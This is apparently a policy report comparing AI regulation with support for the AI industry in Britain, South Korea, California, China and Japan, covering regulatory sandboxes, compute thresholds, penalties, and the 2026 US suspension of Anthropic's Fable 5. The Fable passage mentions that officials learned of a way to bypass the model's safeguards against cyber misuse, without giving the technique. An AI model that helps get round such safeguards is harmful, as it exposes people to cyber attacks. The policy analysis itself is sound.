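In May 2026 the British government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let ministers temporarily change or suspend laws for firms taking part in a trial. In September the Chancellor promised that the powers would be ready in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) sets out how a trial would work. Ministers identify a law that blocks a product and legislate for a sandbox. Firms apply, agree limits and safeguards, and test the product on the live market. Officials monitor the trial and can stop it if it becomes dangerous. If the trial succeeds, the government can make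 the legal change permanent for everyone.

The AI Growth Lab would be one of these sandboxes. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the technology department's original plan, gives radiology as an example. British regulations on medical radiation require a registered professional to take legal responsibility for interpreting a scan, so an AI system can assist but cannot work alone. In the Lab, a hospital could try letting the system interpret scans alone, under supervision.

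The same plan says that some laws, including "safety provisions", should be "red lines" that no trial may touch. But the radiation rules are safety provisions, because they exist to protect patients and do so partly by requiring a responsible professional. The department cannot consistently rule out trials of safety provisions and call this one a good candidate for a trial. When it later asks the public which laws should be exempt from trials, its examples are human rights, consumer rights, workers' protection and intellectual property, with no mention of safety.

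Ministers have since offered reassurance but little detail. In March a member of the Lords asked whether safety obligations would be among the red lines. The minister promised "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety", according to Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*. Officials design safeguards for each trial, so they differ from red lines, which would be in the Act. In its July guide to the sandboxes, the government also promises safeguards but names no law that ministers could never relax.

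DSIT wants applications to the Lab from start-ups, large listed companies and "global AI developers alike". This openness makes sense if the aim is to learn whether a rule is out of date, since the answer doesn't depend on who owns the company, but it is a poor fit for industrial policy. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) adds that the first trials would favour products that match the priorities of Sovereign AI. The state could then own shares in a company, choose it for a trial and decide whether the trial had succeeded. DSIT is considering whether central government or the regulators of each sector should run the Lab. Using sector regulators would keep the choice and assessment of trials further from the ministers who promote the companies.

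The power to make changes permanent is the most important part of the Bill. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill* (Carr, 2026), a former designer of regulatory reforms compares it to "the mother of all Henry VIII powers". Such powers let ministers amend Acts of Parliament through secondary legislation, which MPs can normally accept or reject but not rewrite. Carr approves of the power, arguing that Parliament has too little time to keep laws up to date. He points out that privately owned e-scooters are still illegal on public roads years after the transport department proposed a bill to deal with them. He is right about the delay, but a product that works for six months with close supervision and a few carefully chosen firms may do worse when anyone can sell it. Publishing trial results and having someone outside the sponsoring department evaluate them would be a modest requirement in exchange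 for a faster procedure.

The EU's sandboxes help firms comply with the rules more than they exempt them. The AI Act required each member state to set up at least one, originally by August 2026. Small firms generally take part free of charge. Participants get guidance from the regulator and a report they can later use as evidence of compliance. If they follow the agreed plan in good faith, the regulator will not fine them for breaking the Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. DSIT's plan would likewise leave consumers' right to compensation unchanged. The Omnibus lets the AI Office run a further sandbox at EU level, with priority for small firms and small mid-caps. On the four tests, the EU scheme does better than Britain's, because it favours firms with few compliance staff and relies less on suspending rules.

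Neither scheme would solve the main problem for many firms. The Royal Statistical Society told DSIT in its *RSS submission to AI Growth Lab call for evidence* (2026) that the Lab would make adopting AI somewhat easier but would not address the biggest barriers, such as a lack of skills.

### What financial sandboxes achieved

DSIT predicts that firms in the Growth Lab will receive 6.6 times more investment than they would otherwise. It attributes the figure to a 2023 OECD report on sandboxes, along with a claim that sandboxes get products to market 40% faster. Both figures are based on experience in finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016.

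A more careful 2020 study for the Bank for International Settlements, by economists including Giulio Cornelli and Sebastian Doerr, found a much smaller effect on funding. It compared firms that entered the FCA's sandbox with similar firms that had not, or had not yet. Entrants raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. A later version also found that they were more likely to survive. Comparing similar firms matters because regulators pick promising applicants, who would have attracted more money than the average start-up anyway. Even matched firms can differ in ways that researchers don't see, so the true effect may be smaller still.

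The FCA's own review of the sandbox's first year was also positive. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group continued towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after the test. These figures are weak evidence of the sandbox's effect because they leave out firms that dropped out or never got in.

DSIT uses the FCA's record as evidence for sandboxes that change the law. But the FCA mostly helped firms within existing law, through restricted licences, individual guidance and occasional waivers of its own rules, and it could not suspend an Act of Parliament. If anything, its record suggests that much of the benefit comes from a regulator's attention and the signal this sends to investors, which a government can provide without relaxing any safety duty. The 40% figure refers to the time a firm took to get authorised, which is useful to the firm,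 but none of these figures measures harm to customers.

### Rules to keep out of any relaxation

A ban on relaxing any safety rule would be too broad. It would keep the rule that a human must take responsibility for every scan, even if an AI system made fewer mistakes. Governments should protect the level of safety and let firms prove that they can reach it another way. The Omnibus offers a useful model. It lets the Commission limit some AI Act duties for AI inside regulated products, but only where other EU law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall.

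Some duties should stay in place even when firms receive exemptions. A sandbox should not relax incident reporting or the power to stop a product, because these make the trial safe. People harmed in a trial should keep their right to compensation, especially as many of them will not have chosen to take part. Every developer should still have to test any model that might plausibly have severely dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or major cyber attacks, and protect its weights from theft.

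Expiry dates on exemptions do not protect against irreversible harms. If a firm uses a temporary exemption to publish the weights of a dangerous model, the model will still be available after the exemption ends. A delivery-robot trial is different, because a regulator can end it and have the robots off the pavement within days.

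## Laws that join industry support to safety duties

South Korea, California and China have each combined support for the AI industry with binding duties on it, although politicians who want to relax safety rules often say that a country must choose between regulating AI companies and having them. Japan's law, by contrast, offers support but imposes almost no enforceable duties.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

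South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* lists the Act's support measures as research funding, data infrastructure, training, and help for start-ups and exporters. Since 21 July, public bodies have also had to give AI products priority consideration, according to Edaily's *Six months of the AI Basic Act* (2026).

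The same Act regulates "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and energy, the labelling of AI-generated content, and the safety of high-performance systems. *A second look at Korea's AI Basic Act* (Yoon, 2026) explains that a system counts as high-performance only if it used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, uses cutting-edge technology, and threatens grave harm to people's basic rights. The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce the risks and keep monitoring the system. This is much narrower than the EU's rule, where a tenth of that compute is enough to presume systemic risk.

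The penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $22,000). Cooley lists failing to appoint a local representative and disobeying a corrective order among the punishable acts. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore normally face an order first, and a fine only if it ignored the order. For a company the size of LG, the order matters more than such a small fine.

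The Ministry of Science and ICT is deferring even these fines, along with investigations, for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves. Legally, this is a smaller concession than the EU's delay because companies are still bound by the duties, but a company that ignores them is unlikely to be caught until serious harm occurs. The deferral also covers OpenAI and Google as well as Korean start-ups.

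The grace period ends in January 2027, but the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, wants a longer one. It argues that the government still has not settled the detailed criteria, according to Kim (2026), *Employers call for a longer reprieve from AI Basic Act sanctions*. Kim also cites a survey presented in January, the month the law took effect, in which only 2% of 101 start-ups said they had a compliance plan and were preparing. The survey is small and early, but it suggests that many firms were waiting to see whether the government was serious, and another extension would reward them for waiting.

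Most of the confusion is about labels and definitions. Cho (2026) reports in *Gaps in interpretation across the AI Basic Act* that, of 461 online enquiries to the government's help desk by late September, 212 concerned transparency duties and 117 concerned what counts as high-impact AI. The ministry could extend the grace period for those rules and still begin enforcing the duties on high-performance systems, which few start-ups could trigger.

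Parliament is considering amendments that would loosen parts of the AI Basic Act and tighten others. Ahn (2026), in *About ten bills to amend the AI Basic Act*, counts nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would drop the labelling duty where AI only helped with simple edits such as colour correction. Another would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety, which would partly make up for the narrow definition of high-performance AI.

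*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, praises the Act's industrial policy but criticises its labelling rules and compute threshold as blunt. ITIF would prefer oversight based on how systems perform. The criticism is fair for a threshold used alone, but Korea's other two conditions already require a judgement about the system and, if anything, make the safety duties too easy to escape.

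### South Korea's contest to build national models

Alongside the law, the government is paying companies to develop large models. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build Korean models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Teams get computing power, and the ministry eliminates some teams at each stage.

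LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI led the first five teams. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. It decided that Naver's model was not independent enough because the model reused a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. A start-up, Motif Technologies, then joined through an extra selection round.

In August the ministry eliminated Motif too, although its model had the best test score. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the results on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index: 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said that 47 was the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China. (Downing described Mistral's Large 4 in the same way in October, when it scored 38, so one of the two claims must be wrong unless the scores come from different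 versions of the index.)

Lee (2026) explains in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts awarded 35 and users 25, and the ministry said that Motif did less well on usability. Motif objected and asked for detailed scores, but only the other three teams remained in October. Choosing a useful model over a high-scoring one is defensible, but the government has cut off the company that came closest to the contest's original target. Critics of picking winners predict this sort of mistake.

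The contest gave some weight to safety, since the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. But scoring risk management is weaker than making safety a condition of funding, because a team with poor safety can make up the points elsewhere.

Each remaining team is getting about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months. *GPU support worth 120 billion won for three "national AI" teams* (Ahn, 2026) reports that renting these chips would cost about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team. That is over 1,300 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

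The grant also shows how far Korean developers are from the Act's threshold. A B200 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 9 × 10^14 operations a second.

1,000 chips × 182 days × 86,400 seconds × 9 × 10^14 operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

A team that spent the whole grant on one model would exceed the EU's threshold but reach only a seventh of Korea's. Korea can therefore support all three teams now without any of them facing its toughest safety duties, unless they add a lot of their own computing power.

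A planned government programme for frontier models, separate from the contest, could easily produce the first Korean model large enough to meet the compute condition. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into the programme from March 2027, a month after it expects to choose two finalists in the contest. At the rental price above, 10^26 FLOP would cost about 280 billion won, or 6% of that budget.

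The state would also own part of the company that built it. *Vice-minister says national model project will continue* (Ahn, 2026) reports that Ryu Je-myung, the second vice-minister for science, describes the 4.7 trillion won as an equity investment that private money should match. His ministry also enforces the AI Basic Act, so state ownership would create the usual conflict of interest on a much larger scale than with Britain's small stakes.

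Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hopes instead to come close to China's best models. The latest scores support his caution. *Last golden time to catch up with the AI leaders* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the top scores in November were 63 for the United States, 60 for China and 47 for Korea. Korea's top score was about 75% of the American one and came from the team the government had eliminated.

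The deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has rejected calls to slow AI development. *Bae says no to slowing AI* (Park, 2026) reports his argument that slowing down means something very different for a country that is behind than for one that leads. He also said that AI needs brakes that work. His argument is somewhat persuasive against a general pause but much less so against testing, because models that trail the frontier can still be dangerous.

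Korea's science ministry plans to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on safety, according to *Safety budget 224 times smaller than performance and infrastructure* (Park, 2026). Equal spending would be unrealistic because chips cost much more than safety researchers. But a ratio like Korea's is a choice, since Britain's October Budget gave its safety institute twice as much new money as its Sovereign AI Fund.

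### California's SB 53

California is home to most of the leading American developers, so its legislators were regulating some of the state's largest employers and taxpayers. Their first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to fully shut down the model. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance.

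Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill based its rules on a model's size and cost rather than on how people used it. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is true, but it supports adding rules for small models more than it supports having none for large ones.

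A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers, those above both the law's compute and revenue thresholds, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. All developers above the compute threshold, whatever their revenue, must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

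SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in that it regulates disclosure rather than release. It sets no risk threshold at which a company must withhold a model, and it requires no outside audit. The company writes its own framework, and the state can penalize it for violating its commitments but can't penalize it for making weak ones.

SB 53 also set lower fines than SB 1047. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $100 million on a $1 billion training run. SB 53 allows fines only against the large developers, and caps them at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

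Both bills included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who cannot afford their own. SB 53 sets up a group to design it and report to the legislature by January 2027, but the work depends on legislative funding, and SB 53 provided none. California's safety duties are therefore in force, while the industry support is still mostly a plan. CalCompute would also do little for the companies subject to those duties, since they already have far more computing power than the state could buy.

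Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the group had misread the framework. The dispute shows a weakness of letting companies write their own rules, because violations are hard to prove when the wording is vague. No penalty under the law seems to have become public since.

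SB 53 still appears to stand, and no court is known to have blocked it. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and some companies want pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones.

### China's filing system

China supports its AI industry with far more money than California does. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (over $8 billion), and cities including Shenzhen and Shanghai give companies vouchers for computing time.

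China has also required companies to file generative AI services with regulators since August 2023. The rule covers services offered to the public in China that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and regulators interpret this broadly. A company assesses its own service and sends the results to the provincial internet regulator, which tests the service before passing the application to the national regulator. The procedure is called filing, but in practice a company cannot launch without approval. Firms that build on a model that has already been filed usually face a simpler registration, so a small company does not have to repeat all the model developer's work.

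Much of this system concerns content control rather than catastrophic risk. The technical standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, people's legal rights and reliability in sensitive uses. Companies need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. They also need 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and it may refuse no more than 5%. A model could pass all these tests and still give useful help to someone making a biological weapon.

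China's rules exempt research and services not offered to the Chinese public. This leaves a gap for open-weight models, because the main check applies to offering a public service rather than to publishing the weights. China's 2025 safety framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance.

Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend its service, which is a serious threat to a consumer business, and other laws provide for fines. Regulators have also made concessions to industry. An April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version sensibly loosened this requirement, calling on companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

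More than 600 services had completed the filing by late 2025. DeepSeek and Moonshot both grew under the system, and Moonshot's best model is about three months behind the leading closed ones. Compulsory approval before launch has not prevented China from having strong AI companies. China's experience is much weaker evidence about how catastrophic-risk rules affect companies, because its companies have had to comply with few such rules.

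### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, created a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. The government had already promised over 10 trillion yen (more than $60 billion) in public support for AI and chips by 2030, and it subsidises computing power for Japanese model developers.

The Act requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures but sets no penalty for refusing. When AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give guidance. In January 2026 it asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. The Act gives the government little power over a company that ignores its requests, though public pressure may work on a company that cares about its reputation in Japan, and other Japanese laws still apply.

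### What the four cases can show

The table compares the main terms.

| | South Korea | California | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Chips for model developers, public purchasing, planned equity investment | CalCompute, still at the design stage | State investment fund, compute vouchers | Subsidised compute, funding for AI and chips |
| Main duties | Assess, reduce and monitor risks | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Pass a security assessment, mostly on content | Cooperate with the government |
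| Who is covered | Systems above 10^26 FLOP that meet two further conditions | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Most generative AI services offered to the public | All AI businesses, loosely |
| Penalties | Corrective orders, fines up to 30 million won | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Suspension, fines under other laws | None |
| Since then | Fines on hold until January 2027 | One public accusation, no known penalty | Over 600 services filed by late 2025 | Government request to X over Grok |

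The comparison shows that a government can support AI companies and place binding duties on them at the same time. It cannot show whether safety rules helped or slowed those companies' growth, because the four places have such different industries. California's developers led the world before SB 53 existed, and China has a huge home market and many skilled engineers. Korea's best model apparently beat every Japanese one in August despite Korea's stricter law, but Korea had been deferring fines since January and was handing out chips. To isolate a law's effect, researchers would need something closer to the before-and-after comparisons in the GDPR studies.

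The evidence also covers only fairly light duties. None of these governments has yet had to stop a leading domestic company from releasing a model because of catastrophic risk. The clearest test may come in South Korea, if fines begin in 2027 and the frontier programme then produces a model that meets all three of the Act's conditions. The ministry would then have to enforce the rules against a company it had chosen, equipped and partly funded.

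## Regulating frontier developers based abroad

Most countries that want to regulate frontier AI would be regulating companies based abroad. A British bank that relies on Claude or ChatGPT depends on a company in San Francisco, which needs the US government's permission to serve it. British regulators can fine such a company or forbid it to sell in Britain, but they can't inspect an American data centre without the company's cooperation, and a ban would also harm the bank.

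The bank could lose access if the developer decides that British rules make the market not worth serving, or if the US government orders the developer to stop. British law can affect the developer's decision a good deal, but it has much less influence over the US government's.

### When a developer would leave

A developer that cares only about money should stay in a market if:

expected profit in the market > cost of complying + cost of the precedent

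Profit here means the company's revenue in the country minus the cost of serving customers there, which is what it would lose by leaving. Training costs don't count, because the company pays them whether or not it sells in Britain. A developer can therefore have good reason to stay even when it is losing money overall, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026.

The precedent matters to the company because other governments may copy the rule. But this gives the company a reason to leave only if leaving would make them less likely to copy it. The cost of the precedent is how much leaving would reduce that likelihood, multiplied by what the company would lose if they copied the rule.

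Suppose a company the size of Anthropic earns 3% of its revenue in Britain, or about £1.5 billion a year, and keeps 40% of that after the cost of serving customers. It would lose £600 million a year by leaving. Suppose also that a British law requires independent tests of five models a year at £10 million each, roughly ten times The Future Society's estimate, and that the delays cost the company another £50 million in sales. Finally, suppose the company would lose £2 billion a year if other countries copied the law, and that leaving Britain would make them 10 percentage points less likely to do so.

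£600 million > £100 million + 10% × £2 billion = £300 million

The company stays, because it would gain from leaving only if that made copying more than 25 percentage points less likely, which seems a lot for one medium-sized market. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a developer's fear of imitation could easily matter more to it than the cost of the tests.

Smaller countries are in a weaker position. In a market a tenth of Britain's size, the profit would be £60 million and the delays would cost £5 million, but the tests would still cost £50 million. That leaves a margin of £5 million, which even a small precedent cost could eliminate.

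The cost of complying also depends on what the company already does for other markets. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) argues that companies tend to sell one compliant product everywhere when a rule forces changes early in development, because keeping two versions is then expensive. A company that can comply by switching off a feature is more likely to sell different versions in different places. A safety test does not change the model, so a developer can reuse the results wherever regulators accept them. A rule about training data is much harder to satisfy, because a developer may have to retrain the model for everyone or keep it out of that market.

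Instead of leaving, companies can delay a model or withhold one feature, which costs them far less because most customers keep paying for the older product. The inequality therefore applies to each product separately, and a government should expect many more delays than departures.

### What companies did after threatening to leave

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it stayed after the Act became law. In January 2021, Google told Australian senators that it would withdraw its search engine from the country if a planned law made it pay news publishers. Parliament passed a slightly softened version the next month, and Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. Google's threat may have helped it win concessions, which suggests that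 a company can gain by threatening to leave even if it would not do so.

Some companies do carry out narrower threats. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 because of a similar law, and the block was still in place two years later. Meta earned little from news, so it lost little revenue by removing it. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for cloud backups, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted backups, but it kept selling iPhones in Britain.

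The best evidence on AI models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of these later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Meta delayed or withheld releases most often, with about 26% of its releases affected in the EU and 15% in the UK.

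GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases, and regulation seems to have been the main cause of 56 of them. Most of this was data-protection law, especially rules on training with personal data, which a developer cannot satisfy by running another test. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. This is only mildly reassuring, because the data ended before August 2026, when the Commission could first enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

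The delays also rarely affected the best models. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market.

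Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe* that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, still wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules. This is sensible, because a delay of several weeks could matter a great deal if a new model finds software flaws faster than the old one and attackers elsewhere already have it. But a developer's threat to leave the British market altogether deserves considerable scepticism.

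### The US restriction on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available.

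Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an interest in making these claims, and the government's evidence has not become public.

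The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg and reported by Fortune (2026). It dropped the controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

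Britain had no law requiring developers to test their models, and AISI had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before release. AISI still reportedly lost access along with everyone else, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. Light regulation therefore did not protect Britain from a decision in Washington. GovAI concludes that American national-security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

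On 7 July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the episode in its report *Science diplomacy*. It warned that Britain might not be able to rely on its allies for access to technology. The committee also called for an overall plan for technology sovereignty, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that ministers had declined on national security grounds to list the capabilities Britain needs.

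The committee also criticised the government's idea of "sovereignty as leverage", which Computer Weekly explains as the view that Britain can have a sovereign capability without owning every layer of the technology. The idea is reasonable for a country that supplies something others cannot replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chip-making machines. American developers value Britain's testing expertise, but that expertise evidently did not give Britain enough leverage to keep its access in June.

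### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 19 October, the British government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it powers over the developers Britain's critical services depend on. It said it wanted to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. The details would be set in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

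In a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says that ministers could use the powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. A developer could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model. This could include the developer of an open-weight model, which might not know that the British company was using it.

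Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. This is a strong objection because the power is so broad. She also argues that Britain depends on quick access to foreign models for its cyber defence, and cites GovAI's 7% figure as evidence that regulation already delays that access. The figure is accurate, but most of those delays came from privacy law, and none affected the top-ranked model at the time.

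### Reynolds and his critics

Seven weeks after the government tabled that clause, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models before release. He told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the best models if it passed such a law, and that no country could pass it alone. He argued that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, as Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

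Reynolds is right that Britain cannot slow down American and Chinese laboratories by itself, but it could use a testing law to find out whether a model is dangerous before British hospitals and power companies rely on it. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already sets such terms, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has left.

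The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for independent testing before release the previous day. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) says she compared it with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The comparison with medicines partly supports both sides. Foreign drug companies accept the need for British approval because they want British customers, but some drugs reach smaller markets late.

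Oli Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that most frontier developers have already accepted voluntary principles, agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, that could largely meet the need for testing. If they keep those promises, a law requiring the same tests would add little to their costs. The companies might still dislike losing the right to stop testing, and a legal duty would set a stronger precedent than a promise.

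Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with the October clause, though the two don't strictly contradict each other. He opposed a duty to test before every release, while the clause would let ministers demand tests from particular suppliers. But if a testing duty might drive companies away, so might an open-ended power to inspect and penalise them, which is harder to plan for than a fixed duty with a published timetable.

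Since shelving an earlier plan for an AI safety law, the government has given other reasons for not legislating. In the autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law, since a developer that copies without permission usually risks a lawsuit, not prosecution. Even if Narayan were right, a rule against training models in Britain would not protect people from models trained in California.

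Reynolds's best point is that if a test took a month, British security teams might have to defend against attackers who already had the new model. Parliament could deal with this by letting vetted defenders use a model while testers examine it, much as Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos.

### Trade talks and the Tech Prosperity Deal

A testing law could also cause a dispute between governments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, raises the possibility that the Trump administration would treat foreign rules on American models as overreach. The United States might then punish Britain in an unrelated area of trade, even if the developer were willing to comply.

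The UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal links cooperation on technology to trade. The two governments signed it in September 2025 to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, including through joint work between AISI and its American counterpart. The deal is not legally binding, so it does not stop Parliament from regulating AI. But its text made its start depend on progress on a wider trade agreement, and the United States suspended it in December 2025, reportedly to seek concessions on food standards and Britain's tax on digital services.

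Canada had faced similar pressure that June. Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The pressure worked because Canada, unlike Britain, sends most of its exports to the United States. A tax is also easier to portray as an attack on American companies than a safety test is. And Washington would find it awkward to argue that governments should not check models' safeguards after blocking a model over its safeguards in June.

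A testing law would be easier to defend in trade talks if it applied equally to British, American and Chinese developers and accepted test results from abroad. Exempting British companies would give American negotiators good evidence of discrimination, and it would help hardly any of those companies, since no British-controlled company is known to train models of this size.

### Joint rules and the 2027 G20 presidency

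Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code". According to Business Quarter, the government's proposals include a Manchester Compact on AI safety, and Burnham wants agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the talks finish.

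Developers have less reason to leave countries that share rules. Suppose ten countries, each with the small market in the earlier example, accept the same tests. A developer that left all ten would lose £600 million a year, while the tests would still cost it £50 million in total. The precedent would also matter less, because many of the countries that might have copied the rule would already have it.

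The G20 has an advantage over a group of customers because it includes the United States and China, the only governments that can readily send inspectors into most frontier laboratories. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so either country could block a strong agreement or sign one and ignore it. If either did so, following Reynolds's argument would leave Britain waiting indefinitely for a law that no country could pass alone.

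Britain could get some of the same benefit sooner by aligning with the EU. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recommends matching the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems, and notes that the EU's larger market gives it a better chance of influencing companies worldwide. Developers already have to evaluate such models to sell them in the EU. If Britain accepted those evaluations, its law would add little to developers' costs, and it could ask for extra tests only where AISI saw a specific gap. Britain would have less say over the rules, but it would not have to copy the EU's stricter enforcement of privacy law, which seems to have caused most of the delays there.

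### How much domestic firms reduce the dependence

A domestic supplier would have made only a modest difference in June, because customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. An order covering every American model would be far more serious, and a domestic alternative has to be able to handle that case.

For the first few months, a French or Chinese open-weight model running on a hospital's own machines would be adequate, though a Chinese one would need careful security checks. A domestic firm becomes more useful over time, because someone has to fix faults, adapt the model to new uses and eventually replace it. Foreign developers may stop publishing their weights, and a country without its own engineers would have trouble continuing this work.

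Domestic firms also depend on foreign chips, cloud services and investors. The government should therefore assess what each firm would need from abroad to keep its service running for a year, and support the firms that would need the least from abroad.

A domestic competitor gives the government more bargaining power over a foreign developer, but it may also take some of that developer's customers, which makes leaving the market a little more attractive. But a developer that leaves loses its remaining customers to the competitor and may never win them back.

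Critical services can prepare for losing access to a foreign model without waiting for a national champion. Bristows, a law firm, advises companies to review the clauses in AI contracts that cover export controls and suspension. These clauses can set out who pays for an interruption, but services such as hospitals also need a way to keep running. Regulators could require operators of critical services to keep a second model ready and practise switching to it. British firms could compete to supply that model, which would have to pass the same safety tests as the first.

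## Who governments meet and who pays for lobbying

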